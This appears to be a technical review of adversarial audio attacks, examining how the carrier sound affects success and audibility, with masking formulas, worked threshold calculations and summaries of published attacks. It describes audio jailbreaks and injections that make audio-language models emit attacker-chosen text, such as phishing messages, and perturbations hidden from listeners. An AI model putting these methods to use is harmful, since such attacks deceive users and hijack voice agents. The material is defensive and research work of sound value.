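# How the benign carrier signal shapes adversarial success in audio attacks

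## Carriers, perturbations and the models that hear them

An adversarial audio attack is a small, computed change to a sound recording that makes a machine-learning model respond as the attacker chose, while the recording still sounds roughly the same to people. The original recording is called the *carrier*, and the change is called the *perturbation*. The carrier may be speech, music, an everyday sound such as rain or traffic, steady noise, or silence.

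A perturbation of a given size can have different effects on different carriers. One that is inaudible under a pop song can be obvious in the pause between two sentences, and a model may be easier to steer with one kind of carrier than with another. These differences come from human hearing, how models process sound, and how researchers measure the size of a perturbation.

Perturbations, which alter the waveform, are one of several families of attack. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks by where the attacker intervenes: the words, the manner of speaking (accent, emotion, age), the waveform, or the model's internal representations. A harmful request read aloud in a sad voice is also an attack, but it has no benign carrier, since any listener can hear the request.

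### The basic problem

Digital audio is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of sound. Write x for the carrier, δ for a perturbation of the same length, and f for the model. The attacked sound is then x + δ. The attacker picks a target output y and looks for a δ that produces it without being too large. In the simplest version of the form that Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give, the problem is:

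minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

The loss ℓ shrinks as the model's output approaches y. The bars give the perturbation's size, usually measured as the largest change to any single sample. The limit ε is the *perturbation budget*. Without it the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could drown out the carrier with a recording of someone speaking the target phrase.

Qin and colleagues also require that f(x) differ from y, so that the carrier alone does not already give the attacker the result. A trial with the carrier and no perturbation is an *unaltered-carrier control*. This control adds little when the output is a transcript, but it matters a good deal when the output is a chatbot's answer, which varies from run to run and with the question. Only the control shows the effect of the carrier alone.

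Attacks usually add the perturbation directly to the carrier, but some alter the carrier in other ways. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, change the compressed code of a neural audio codec (a network that shrinks sound files), and their ε limits the size of that change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, pass the carrier through short learned filters. The ε values from two papers are therefore comparable only if they limit the same quantity.

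Most of this work uses *white-box attacks*, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether slightly raising or lowering each sample of the waveform would reduce the loss. The attacker makes many of these small changes, and together they form δ. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's implementation of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech this way. They chose ten wrong transcriptions for each of 100 speech recordings and got the model to output every one exactly.

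Access to the weights is a strong assumption, but it is less restrictive than it looks because developers publish the weights of many audio models. Chen and colleagues computed attacks on public models and sent the clips that worked to commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. The two agents most closely related to the public models showed the intended misbehaviour in 52% to 98% of trials, depending on its type.

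An attacker usually computes δ for one carrier. A *universal perturbation* is a single δ computed to work on many. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025), for example, trained short attack snippets on one set of recordings from a speech corpus and evaluated them on another. The attacker can reuse such a perturbation but cannot fit it under a particular carrier's loud moments, because it was computed without knowledge of that carrier. A clip can also be made to work across many user instructions. Chen and colleagues kept the carrier fixed, trained against 100 user instructions, and tested on 100 new ones. This shows robustness to what the user asks, but leaves open whether the same perturbation would work on another carrier.

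### From waveform to transcript or answer

Whisper, the speech recogniser that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, processes sound much as most current models do. It takes audio in 30-second segments of 480,000 samples. Software first cuts each segment into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. For each window, it measures how much sound there is at each frequency and pools the results into 80 bands on the mel scale. These bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing resolves pitch. The logarithms of the band values form a *log-mel spectrogram*, in effect a picture 80 rows high and about 3,000 columns wide.

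The *audio encoder*, a stack of neural network layers, turns this picture into about 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. A decoder then generates the transcript from those vectors, one piece of text at a time.

Because of the logarithm, an attacker using a fixed perturbation can change the model's input far more where the carrier is quiet than where it is loud. Suppose the perturbation adds at most 0.001 to the amplitude in one band. If the carrier's amplitude in that band is 0.1, the level rises by less than 0.1 decibels. If the carrier's amplitude is 0.002, the level can rise by 3.5 decibels. Listeners also have the best chance of hearing the change in quiet passages.

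A *speech recogniser* such as Whisper outputs only a transcript. An *audio-language model* takes in sound, usually with a written or spoken instruction, and answers in text or speech. In the common design, a smaller network called a projector converts the encoder's vectors into the kind the language model uses for words, and the language model generates an answer from them. *FireRedAudio* (2026) is a recent example. It converts audio into a log-mel spectrogram with 100 columns a second. An encoder initialised from Whisper's weights halves that to 50 vectors a second, and an adapter compresses them further before they reach the language model.

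*Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) reports that most audio-language models default to an encoder from a speech recogniser, typically Whisper's. A recording of rain or a string quartet thus often enters the model through a network first trained to transcribe speech. Radford and colleagues did include segments without speech in Whisper's training data, but at a reduced rate, and they trained the model to mark those segments as having nothing to transcribe.

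In an older arrangement, the cascade, a separate recogniser writes a transcript and a text-only language model answers it. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, object that evaluations often group cascades with models that reason on the audio directly. The difference is large for attacks, because a perturbation must first produce a false transcript to fool a cascade, and someone could read and check that transcript, whereas it can change a direct model's answer without any transcript existing.

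Some encoders output *continuous* vectors, which can take any value, while others output *discrete* tokens. To make a token, the system compares each vector with a fixed list, the codebook, and passes on only the number of the nearest entry. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) gives two ways of making such tokens, using a neural codec with a built-in rounding step or clustering the vectors from an existing encoder. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) uses 13-bit tokens at 25 a second, which come to 325 bits a second, while continuous features for the same speech need orders of magnitude more. However, *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) reports that rounding loses information about phonetics, emotion and the speaker's identity, and that continuous features consistently do better.

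Large audio language models now mostly take continuous input. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists tables in which nine of the seventeen models from 2025 use it, as do ten of the eleven from the first half of 2026. Luo and colleagues argue that continuous input keeps more of the sound's nuance and also leaves more room for adversarial changes.

Discrete tokens did not protect models as a class when Chen and colleagues attacked thirteen of them (nine continuous, three discrete and one hybrid). In principle, rounding should hinder an attacker in two ways. A change too small to alter the nearest codebook entry has no effect, and a hard choice between entries has no gradient to follow. Chen and colleagues overcame the second obstacle with a smooth approximation. Only SpeechGPT, a discrete model from 2023, resisted, producing the attacker's text in 23%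 to 57% of trials, depending on the kind of misbehaviour, while averages for the other models were above 91%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of just 1,000 audio tokens, against more than 16,300 in the other two discrete models. That is plausible, but SpeechGPT is a single old model that differs from newer ones in many respects besides vocabulary.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

The *signal-to-noise ratio* compares the power of the carrier with the power of the perturbation, in decibels:

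SNR = 10 log₁₀ (P(x) / P(δ))

Here P is the average of the squared samples. A higher figure means the perturbation is quieter relative to the carrier. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, each tenfold difference in amplitude corresponds to 20 decibels.

If a perturbation has a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.001 and the carrier has an RMS amplitude of 0.1, the carrier is 100 times larger and the carrier-to-perturbation ratio is 40 dB. In a quiet passage where the carrier's RMS amplitude is 0.002, the carrier is only twice as large as the same perturbation, and the ratio is 6 dB.

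If the two passages are joined in equal lengths into one clip, the ratio for the whole clip is 37 dB, because the loud half supplies nearly all the carrier's power. That figure does not show that the perturbation is only 6 dB below the carrier for half of the clip. The pauses in speech make it prone to this problem, unlike densely produced music. For a carrier of pure digital silence, P(x) is zero and the ratio in decibels is undefined.

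Papers also compute such ratios differently. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the carrier and write the result as a negative number; their average was −31 dB. Chen and colleagues use average power, but when they score their filtered clips, their clean reference is a copy of the carrier with natural reverberation added, so the reverberation does not count as noise. That choice is defensible, but the resulting figure does not measure how far the clip is from the recording the attacker started with.

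### Three meanings of "unnoticed"

Researchers often write that listeners do not notice the perturbation, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Qin and colleagues set the strictest standard, that a person who hears both x and x + δ cannot tell them apart. They aimed for this by keeping the perturbation under the carrier's *masking threshold*, the level below which the carrier hides an added sound from the ear, and they tested the result on human listeners. Carlini and Wagner's earlier perturbations were very quiet, but people could still hear them.

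A change can also be audible without arousing suspicion. Chen and colleagues shaped their perturbations to resemble room reverberation. A listener might well notice the difference when comparing the attacked clip with the original, but would otherwise hear a recording from a slightly echoing room. The paper's title includes the word "imperceptible", but its distortion figures measure closeness to a reverberated copy of the carrier, which is a weaker property.

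*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) makes the most modest claim, that listeners can still understand the carrier's words, though the distortion may be noticeable. Its carriers are short spoken phrases, such as a question about the weather. Five listeners who were not told what to expect correctly identified the spoken content of 66 attacked clips in all 330 judgements. The clips contained only two different phrases, so repetition may have helped. This kind of claim also applies only to carriers with words, which rules out rain and most instrumental music.

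If a perturbed phone call is full of crackle, a listener who hears it next to the original will notice the difference at once. Played alone, the call might pass for a bad line, and the listener could probably still write down every word. A study that tested only whether listeners could transcribe the words could therefore report complete success.

### From false transcripts to chosen responses

In 2018, attackers aimed to make a speech recogniser produce a false transcript, since a transcript was its only output. Speech was the obvious carrier, but Carlini and Wagner also started from clips of classical music and got DeepSpeech to transcribe words that nobody had sung or spoken. The result was striking but had few obvious uses, because people seldom play classical music to a dictation system.

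With audio-language models, attackers could target a chatbot's replies. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on PandaGPT, a chatbot that accepts sound. When the user asked it to describe a recording, it replied with text the attacker had chosen, in one example a phishing message. In another, the reply contained an instruction that the model kept following later in the conversation. The paper gives a handful of proof-of-concept examples, with no limit on perturbation size and no attempt at stealth.

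Later attacks pursued two goals, which Roh and colleagues distinguish as *jailbreaks*, which try to get harmful text out of a model that would normally refuse, and *injection*, which makes the model emit one particular string. They argue that injection is harder because the attacker must control the output token by token.

Chen et al. and Roh et al. both widened the choice of carriers because people give audio-language models many kinds of sound. A user may want a meeting transcribed, a place identified from its background noise, or a song named, and Chen et al. build their threat model on requests like these. An attacker can therefore choose a recording that suits the situation. Roh et al. used routine banking requests against a financial voice agent, interview answers in English and Mandarin against a hiring system, and music against classifiers that look for AI-generated or copyrighted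 tracks.

The test for success has become less strict. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly. For open-ended answers, researchers often use another model to judge success. On one set of 100 harmful requests, the attack in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* had an average *success rate* (the share of attacked inputs that count as successes) of 46% under one automated judge and 75% under another. A gap that wide could easily hide a difference between speech and music, so carriers are most safely compared within a single study that uses the same judge for all of them.

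## How a carrier hides added sound from the ear

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible, and engineers could calculate this effect long before anyone attacked a speech recogniser. MP3 and similar formats save space by storing sound coarsely, which adds noise. The encoder calculates how much noise the music will cover in each part of the spectrum and is designed to keep the added noise below that level. *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* (Painter and Spanias, 2000) reviews this calculation and the hearing experiments behind it. An attacker can run the same calculation on a carrier and use the result as the limit on a perturbation.

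### What the ear misses

Even in a silent room, people cannot hear sounds below a certain level. Hearing researchers state levels in decibels of sound pressure level (dB SPL), measured from a fixed reference close to the faintest tone a good ear can detect. All sound levels below are in these units. The faintest audible level, the *absolute threshold of hearing*, depends on frequency. With f in kilohertz, the usual approximation is:

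T_q(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 exp(−0.6 (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

This gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3.4 dB at 1 kHz and −5 dB at 3.3 kHz, where hearing is most sensitive.

The threshold of hearing rises when other sounds are present. Sound entering the inner ear sends waves along a strip of tissue called the basilar membrane, and each frequency makes a different place on the membrane vibrate most. The ear therefore behaves like a row of overlapping filters, each tuned to its own range of frequencies. The width of each filter, called a *critical band*, is about 100 Hz at low frequencies and about 20% of the centre frequency above 500 Hz. *Research on several key technologies in practical speech emotion recognition* (2017) lists the band around 1 kHz as 920 to 1,080 Hz.

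The *Bark scale* renumbers frequencies so that every critical band is one unit wide:

b(f) = 13 arctan(0.76 f) + 3.5 arctan((f / 7.5)²)

On this scale 1 kHz is at 8.5 Bark.

A strong sound, the masker, excites its part of the membrane so much that the ear fails to detect a weaker sound at the same place. This effect, called *masking*, spreads into neighbouring critical bands. It reaches further towards high frequencies than low ones, and the louder the masker, the further up it reaches.

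Noise usually masks better than a tone of the same level. Painter and Spanias give two measured examples with maskers at 80 dB. A narrow band of noise centred on 410 Hz hid a 410 Hz tone at up to 76 dB, which is 4 dB below the masker. A pure tone at 1 kHz hid a narrow band of noise only up to 56 dB, which is 24 dB below the masker.

These examples differ in the hidden sound as well as in the masker, which matters because adversarial perturbations often sound like noise. For noise hidden under noise, Painter and Spanias cite a study of wide-band sounds that found a gap of nearly 26 dB, but they warn that this case is hard to characterise because the result depends on how the two waveforms line up. A noisy carrier may therefore lose much of its advantage when the perturbation is also noisy.

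A loud sound can also mask quieter sounds that come just before or after it. Masking can last for 50 to 300 milliseconds after the loud sound stops, depending on its strength and duration. Masking before the sound starts is significant for only 1 or 2 milliseconds. In one study, the masking threshold 2 milliseconds before the onset was 25 dB lower than during the sound. Researchers disagree about how far back this effect reaches, and practised listeners may show less of it than others.

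### Calculating the masking threshold

The MPEG-1 audio standard, which also defines MP3, includes two models of masking. Attack papers have mostly adapted the first, which Painter and Spanias describe in five steps:

1. Cut the recording into frames of about 12 milliseconds, measure the power at each frequency, and convert it to dB SPL using an assumed playback volume.
2. Find the maskers. A spectral peak at least 7 dB above its surroundings counts as a tone. The energy left over in each critical band counts as one noise masker.
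3. Discard any masker below the absolute threshold. Where two lie within half a Bark of each other, keep only the stronger.
4. Work out how much each remaining masker hides at each frequency.
5. Add these contributions and the absolute threshold together.

The result is the *global masking threshold*, one level for every frequency in every frame.

Step 4 needs a formula for each kind of masker. Let P be the masker's level, b its position in Bark, and d the distance in Bark from the masker up to the frequency of interest. Then:

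tone: T = P − 6.025 − 0.275 b + S(d)

noise: T = P − 2.025 − 0.17 b + S(d)

Qin and colleagues use the constants for tones, and ISIP's *Tone-Masking Noise*, a page of teaching notes, has the same ones. The constants for noise are in the companion page, ISIP's *Noise-Masking Tone*. (The explanatory sentences on both pages swap the masker and the hidden sound, but the headings have them the right way round.)

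S(d) describes how masking fades with distance. Several versions exist, and Qin and colleagues use one with two straight slopes:

S(d) = 27 d, for d ≤ 0

S(d) = (−27 + 0.37 max(P − 40, 0)) d, for d > 0

The masking threshold falls by 27 dB for each Bark below the masker's frequency. It falls more gradually above that frequency if the masker is louder than 40 dB.

Step 5 converts decibels to power, adds, and converts back. If T_j is the contribution of masker j, the global threshold θ at a given frequency is:

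θ = 10 log₁₀ (10^(T_q/10) + Σ_j 10^(T_j/10))

### A worked case at 1 kHz

If the carrier has a single 70 dB masker at 1 kHz and someone adds a quieter sound at the same frequency, S(d) is zero.

| Carrier at 1 kHz | Calculation | Loudest hidden sound |
|---|---|---|
| 70 dB tone | 70 − 6.025 − 0.275 × 8.51 | 61.6 dB |
| 70 dB noise | 70 − 2.025 − 0.17 × 8.51 | 66.5 dB |
| Silence | absolute threshold only | 3.4 dB |

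The noise hides a sound with more than a thousand times the amplitude that silence does.

The masking threshold drops quickly away from the 1 kHz tone. For a 70 dB masker, it falls by 15.9 dB per Bark above the tone, to about 46 dB at 1,165 Hz (one Bark higher) and 30 dB at 1,350 Hz (two Barks higher). It falls faster below the tone, to 35 dB at about 850 Hz (one Bark lower).

The figure for the tone is the least reliable of the three in the table. In the measured example, a 1 kHz tone hid noise only if the noise was at least 24 dB quieter, which would put the limit for a 70 dB tone near 46 dB. Painter and Spanias point out that the first MPEG model assumes a smaller gap than the rule that fits the experiments. The second MPEG model is stricter. *Automatic Minimisation of Masking in Multitrack Audio using Subgroups* (2018) gives its gaps as 29 dB for a tone hiding noise and 6 dB for noise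 hiding a tone, which would put the limits for a 70 dB carrier at 41 and 64 dB.

The models nearly agree on how well noise masks other sounds, but they differ by about 20 dB on tones. An attacker who relies on the first model could leave a hissing perturbation well above the audible level under a held flute note, because the model would classify it as masked.

### What each kind of carrier should offer

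These rules lead to predictions about carriers.

Steady noise should hide added sound most dependably, because it covers the whole frequency range and never pauses. If 70 dB of noise is spread evenly over 20 critical bands, each band holds 57 dB. Near 1 kHz, that hides a sound of up to about 53 dB, even before counting the masking that spreads from neighbouring bands. The lone 70 dB tone hides more at its own frequency, but two Barks away it hides only sounds up to 30 dB. Heavy rain and a loud ventilation fan should come close to steady, evenly spread noise. The main doubt, as noted above, is that noise may hide other noise less well than it hides tones.

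Dense music should also hide a lot of added sound. Drums, cymbals, bass and voices fill most critical bands most of the time, and each drum hit keeps masking for a while after it fades. Painter and Spanias find that masking varies widely across the spectrum even within one frame of a pop recording. In some parts of the spectrum, added noise has to be more than 20 dB below the music to go unheard, while in others less than 3 dB is enough. Some of the music's own high frequencies are inaudible. Music varies too much for a single prediction, however. A solo flute has a few narrow peaks with little between them, and a slow piano piece has long decays into near silence, so both should hide much less than a rock band at the same average level.

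The frequencies at which speech can hide added sound shift several times a second, because vowels put strong energy into low and middle frequencies and sounds like "s" put noise into high ones. Masking continues for 50 to 300 milliseconds after a sound ends, which can cover the short gaps between words, but a pause between sentences may last longer. If the microphone picked up room noise at 30 dB in the band around 1 kHz, the pause can still hide added sound of up to about 26 dB in that band, but the limit falls to 3.4 dB if an editor has replaced the pause with digital silence.

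Everyday sounds differ in which frequencies they mask. Traffic is loud at low frequencies and weaker at high ones. Birdsong consists of short, high whistles, so it should do little to hide added sound at low frequencies unless the recording also has wind or other background noise.

A fully silent carrier hides almost none of the added sound. Noise in the listener's room may cover a faint perturbation, but the attacker cannot control that noise.

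These predictions concern only what listeners hear. For an attack to work, the perturbation must also lie at frequencies the model uses. A heavy bass line can hide a lot of rumble, but that rumble may do little to change a transcript.

### Limiting the change by hearing thresholds

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, built hearing thresholds into an attack on Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit. They computed the threshold of the original carrier once, using the model from MP3 encoding. They then adjusted the waveform step by step towards a false transcript, scaling down further changes wherever the total change so far was close to the threshold. A separate procedure aligned the target words with the parts of the carrier that suited them best.

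Schönherr and colleagues used a white-box attack and fed the audio files directly into the recogniser, without a loudspeaker. The recogniser was trained on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud. The carriers were speech and music, plus birdsong in one of the listening tests.

Obeying the threshold made the attack much harder. Schönherr and colleagues measured failure by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the target. Extra words can push it above 100%. They also varied a margin by which the change could exceed the threshold. For speech carriers and a fixed amount of computation, the error rate was:

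| Permitted excess over the threshold | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No threshold applied | 2% |
| 40 dB | 11% |
| 20 dB | 36% |
| 10 dB | 93% |
| 0 dB | 138% |

The paper reports a success rate of "up to 98%". This matches a separate experiment with much longer computation, in which 98 of 100 trials with speech carriers succeeded when the added sound could exceed the threshold by 40 dB. The figure therefore does not describe an attack that stayed below the threshold. When no excess was allowed, 91 of 100 trials with music carriers still succeeded. Even then, the added sound did not stay entirely below the threshold, because changing one frequency also affects its neighbours. The average excess was about 3 dB for speech and 2 dB for music.

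Twenty-two listeners in a soundproofed room transcribed original and attacked speech. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original and 12.61% for the attacked speech, and none of them recognized the hidden command. This shows that the attack left the original words intelligible, which is the weakest of the three meanings of "unnoticed".

In a second, more demanding test, thirty people (three later excluded) rated several versions of each clip from 0 to 100 against the original. They rated the versions made with hearing thresholds clearly higher than those made without, but usually lower than the original. The closest match was a clip of birdsong, whose attacked versions often scored above 80. Birdsong on its own should hide added sound poorly, so perhaps this recording had other sounds in the background. The test included three birdsong clips, so one good result is weak evidence about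 birdsong in general.

Schönherr and colleagues recommend music or birdsong over speech when the attacker can choose the carrier. They consider the recogniser as well as the listener, because speech contains words that the perturbation must first obscure.

### Finding a perturbation first and hiding it afterwards

Qin and colleagues replaced the scaling with a penalty. They found it hard to fool the recogniser and satisfy the threshold at once from the start, because pushing a large perturbation below the threshold is very difficult, so they handled the two goals in separate stages.

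In the first stage they looked for any small perturbation that produced the target sentence, with the usual limit on the largest change to a sample. In the second they removed that limit and added a penalty for audible sound:

penalty = average over frequencies of max(p_δ − θ_x, 0)

Here p_δ is the perturbation's level at a given frequency and θ_x is the carrier's masking threshold there. The penalty is zero when p_δ is below θ_x. The perturbation can therefore grow large under a loud vowel, while the penalty limits it where the carrier is quiet. Qin and colleagues raised the penalty's weight while the attack kept working and lowered it when the attack failed.

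They treated every masker as a tone. Since noise masks more strongly than a tone, they reasoned that the resulting threshold would be safe for both. Near 1 kHz, this lowers the threshold under a noisy carrier by about 5 dB. The threshold may still be too high for tones, because the constants used to calculate it may be too generous.

To keep the computation stable, Qin and colleagues measured how far a perturbation exceeds the threshold in units of power instead of decibels. Because power grows exponentially with decibel level, a perturbation 3 dB above a threshold of 60 dB is penalized about 5,000 times as heavily as one 20 dB above a threshold of 3 dB. A listener would notice the second one, which would fall in a silent pause. The penalty is therefore strong in loud passages of speech and weak in pauses. Some of the sound that their listeners detected may have been in the pauses, but the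 listening tests did not ask where in a clip people heard a difference.

The attack targeted Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser from Google, and used 1,000 clips of people reading audiobooks as carriers. The attacker's sentences were about as long as the originals. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 attacked clips exactly as the attacker intended, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake.

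Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 listeners online, excluding three who failed simple checks. When listeners heard clips one at a time, they reported noise in 23% of the attacked clips and 19% of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they heard the two versions side by side, they picked out the clean clip 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also improved by about 3% with practice over the session. The perturbations came close to the strict standard that Qin and colleagues had set, but did not quite reach it.

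Masking did not always hide the added sound. Qin and colleagues also applied the masking threshold to stronger perturbations designed to work despite echoes in a simulated room. About half reached their target, and listeners heard noise in 83% of them, compared with 6% of the clean clips in that test.

### Joining the two stages

In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) jointly minimised, from the first step, the recogniser's error on the target sentence and the average amount by which the added sound exceeded the masking threshold. They also restored the distinction between tonal and noise maskers, as *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) had done.

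One experiment tested attacks on a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit, using 50 audiobook clips as carriers and four target sentences. The attack with masking, which hides the perturbation beneath louder sounds in the carrier, produced the target in 95.5% of cases. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which limits the overall size of the perturbation and ignores hearing, succeeded in 94.5%. Masking therefore did not reduce the success rate when the file went directly to the recogniser.

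The perturbations became much larger. The average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 22.7 dB to 7.1 dB, although the paper's abstract describes an improvement. Yet 25 listeners judged the larger perturbations less audible and ranked those clips higher for quality. A perturbation more than 15 dB stronger relative to the carrier can therefore be less noticeable if it is placed where the carrier masks it.

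Both this study and the one by Qin and colleagues asked listeners similar questions:

| Listeners' judgement | Study | Original | Carlini and Wagner's method | With masking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of noise or artefacts | Qin and colleagues | 81% | 34% | 77% |
| Free of noise or artefacts | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Identical to the original | Qin and colleagues | 85% | 24% | 76% |
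| Identical to the original | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| Picked out the original from a pair | Qin and colleagues | – | 82% | 66% |
| Picked out the original from a pair | Ettenhofer and colleagues | – | 80% | 80% |

Masking helped in both studies, but far less in the later one. The more detailed hearing model may be partly responsible, because counting noise maskers as noise raises the threshold and so permits a louder perturbation. The joined computation could also have found worse solutions than the two-stage one. We can't determine the cause from these figures, because the studies also used different recognisers and listeners. Ettenhofer and colleagues tested coworkers and friends, who used whatever headphones or speakers they had. The results do show that a perturbation computed with a masking threshold may still be easy to hear.

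### Choosing the carrier last

The attacks described so far start with a carrier and fit a perturbation to it. In *Disappeared Command*, Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022) reversed this order. Starting from silence, they first computed a sound that a recogniser would recognise as a short Chinese command. They then searched combinations of instrument notes for music that would mask it, scoring each candidate with the masking formulas that Qin and colleagues had used.

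The formulas cover only sounds that occur together, although the paper presents the method as using masking in time as well as in frequency. The search accounts for time only by starting notes at the beginning of frames, which Xu and colleagues recommend keeping to 200 milliseconds or less, roughly how long a sound goes on masking after it ends. This is a sensible but coarse use of the effect, because the search never calculates how much a fading note hides 50 or 150 milliseconds later.

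Xu and colleagues tested the sounds on commercial recognisers from iFlytek, Tencent and Baidu, without access to the models. The average share of characters that matched the target command fell from 81.6% to 69.3% after the researchers added music. The share of complete commands that matched may have been lower. The music had to be instrumental because words in it would have interfered with the command.

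Ten volunteers listened to each sound twice. Three of them made out some of the command on the second hearing when there was no music, but none did when there was. Everyone could hear the music, and a few people still sensed that the clip contained other information. The test therefore shows that the music hid the command's meaning from a small group, which is weaker than showing that the change was inaudible. Xu and colleagues add that people who often hear such clips can identify the hidden content without much difficulty.

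### Where the calculated threshold can be wrong

A sound file does not determine how loudly it will be played, so Qin and colleagues set the carrier's strongest component to 96 dB, and Schönherr and colleagues set it to 95 dB. A listener who plays the file louder than that, or who turns up the volume during a quiet passage, may hear sounds added in a silent pause.

Turning the volume down can also expose a perturbation, because a quieter masker covers a narrower range of frequencies. By the formulas above, a 1 kHz tone at 96 dB hides sound up to about 75 dB at 1,350 Hz. If the listener lowers the volume by 36 dB, the tone drops to 60 dB and a sound at that limit drops to 39 dB. But a 60 dB tone hides only about 13 dB at 1,350 Hz, so the sound is now 26 dB above the masking threshold. In dense music, other maskers would usually still hide it, but a sparse carrier has none near that frequency.

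The thresholds also describe a typical listener under good conditions. The formula for the absolute threshold represents a young person with acute hearing, so it should overestimate how well most adults hear quiet sounds. Similarly, the equal-loudness curves of ISO (2023) apply to people aged 18 to 25 with normal hearing who listen to pure tones from straight ahead. Few people hear a voice message that way. Background noise in a kitchen or a car will hide more added sound than the calculation predicts, while headphones and repeated listening help people notice small differences.

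Finally, the model simplifies how the ear works. It adds up the effects of separate maskers as if they did not interact, and it leaves out how the waveforms line up. It also relies on the energy in each band. Painter and Spanias say this approach may hold only when the masker is at least as wide in frequency as the sound it hides. A broad, hissing perturbation added to a few pure notes does not meet that condition.

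Timing adds a further error. Qin and colleagues used frames that are 128 milliseconds long at the sampling rate of their recordings, about ten times the length of an MPEG frame. When a word or drum hit begins partway through a frame, the calculation treats it as masking the whole frame, including the quiet part before it. A perturbation a few tens of milliseconds before the onset can then count as hidden, although masking in the ear reaches back only a millisecond or two. Carriers with sudden starts after silence, such as speech and solo percussion, are the most prone to this error, and steady noise is the least.

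## How audible change is limited and measured

A masking threshold is the most careful limit in use, but many attacks use a simpler one because it is easier to compute. Researchers often score the finished clips with measures from telephone engineering or speech synthesis. Most of these limits and scores take little account of how much change the carrier can mask, so the same figure can correspond to an inaudible change in one recording and an obvious change in another.

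### Limits on amplitude

A common limit caps the change to any single sample:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker can enforce this cap simply by trimming any sample that exceeds it, but it ignores the carrier entirely. Suppose ε is 0.001 of full scale and a full-scale tone plays at 96 dB. A perturbation in the form of a tone near 1 kHz can then reach 36 dB. The masking formulas of the previous section give very different results for this one sound:

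| Carrier | Loudest hidden sound near 1 kHz | The 36 dB perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady noise, 57 dB in that band | 53 dB | 17 dB below the threshold |
| A 70 dB tone two Barks lower | 30 dB | 6 dB above |
| Pause with 30 dB of room noise in that band | 26 dB | 10 dB above |
| Digital silence | 3.4 dB | 33 dB above |

The *relative peak level*, which Carlini and Wagner used, adjusts for how loud the recording is overall:

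dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀ max |δᵢ| − 20 log₁₀ max |xᵢ|

One loud moment in the carrier can distort the perturbation's measured relative level. If a door slams during a spoken message and triples the highest peak, the relative level improves by 9.5 dB, although the perturbation remains just as audible in the pauses.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested such measures on one-second spoken commands. They asked 18 people to judge the attacked clips and concluded that the usual measures do not reliably reflect what listeners hear. The same two researchers used 36 people in the published version (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022) and reached the same conclusion.

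The demonstration page *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* notes that earlier work treated relative peak levels below −32 dB as acceptable. It includes recordings around that level in which, according to the researchers, the perturbation is easy to hear. By relative peak level, a clip at −35 dB should sound cleaner than one at −25 dB, but the alternative measure the researchers propose scores them at −8 and −9 dB, which makes the first slightly worse.

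Vadillo and Santana used universal perturbations, each computed for many recordings of one command. They had first tried perturbations computed for single clips and had no doubt that those were imperceptible. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to louder perturbations, and a crude measure may do little harm when the change is tiny.

The signal-to-noise ratio uses the whole clip instead of two samples, but loud passages dominate it. *Segmental* signal-to-noise ratio reduces this problem by calculating the ratio for each short segment and averaging the results in decibels. For the half-loud, half-quiet clip described earlier, it gives 23 dB instead of 37 dB. *Dompteur* (2021), a study of a speech recogniser modified to ignore sounds that people cannot hear, uses the segmental ratio as a stand-in for perceived quality. The segmental ratio does not account for masking, and it is undefined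 for any segment of digital silence.

### Distances between spectra

*Log-spectral distance* compares the two recordings frequency by frequency. If L(t, k) is the level in decibels at time t and frequency k, a common form is:

LSD = average over t of √( average over k of (Lₓ(t, k) − Lₓ₊δ(t, k))² )

Like a log-mel spectrogram, this measure works with logarithms, so it is most sensitive where the carrier is quiet.

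This measure matches hearing more closely than a whole-clip ratio does, but it breaks down for digital silence, whose level is minus infinity. Software avoids this by adding a small constant. A hiss at −60 dB then counts as a change of about 20 dB if the constant is equivalent to −80 dB, but 60 dB if it is equivalent to −120 dB, so the score for a silent carrier depends largely on which constant the programmer chose.

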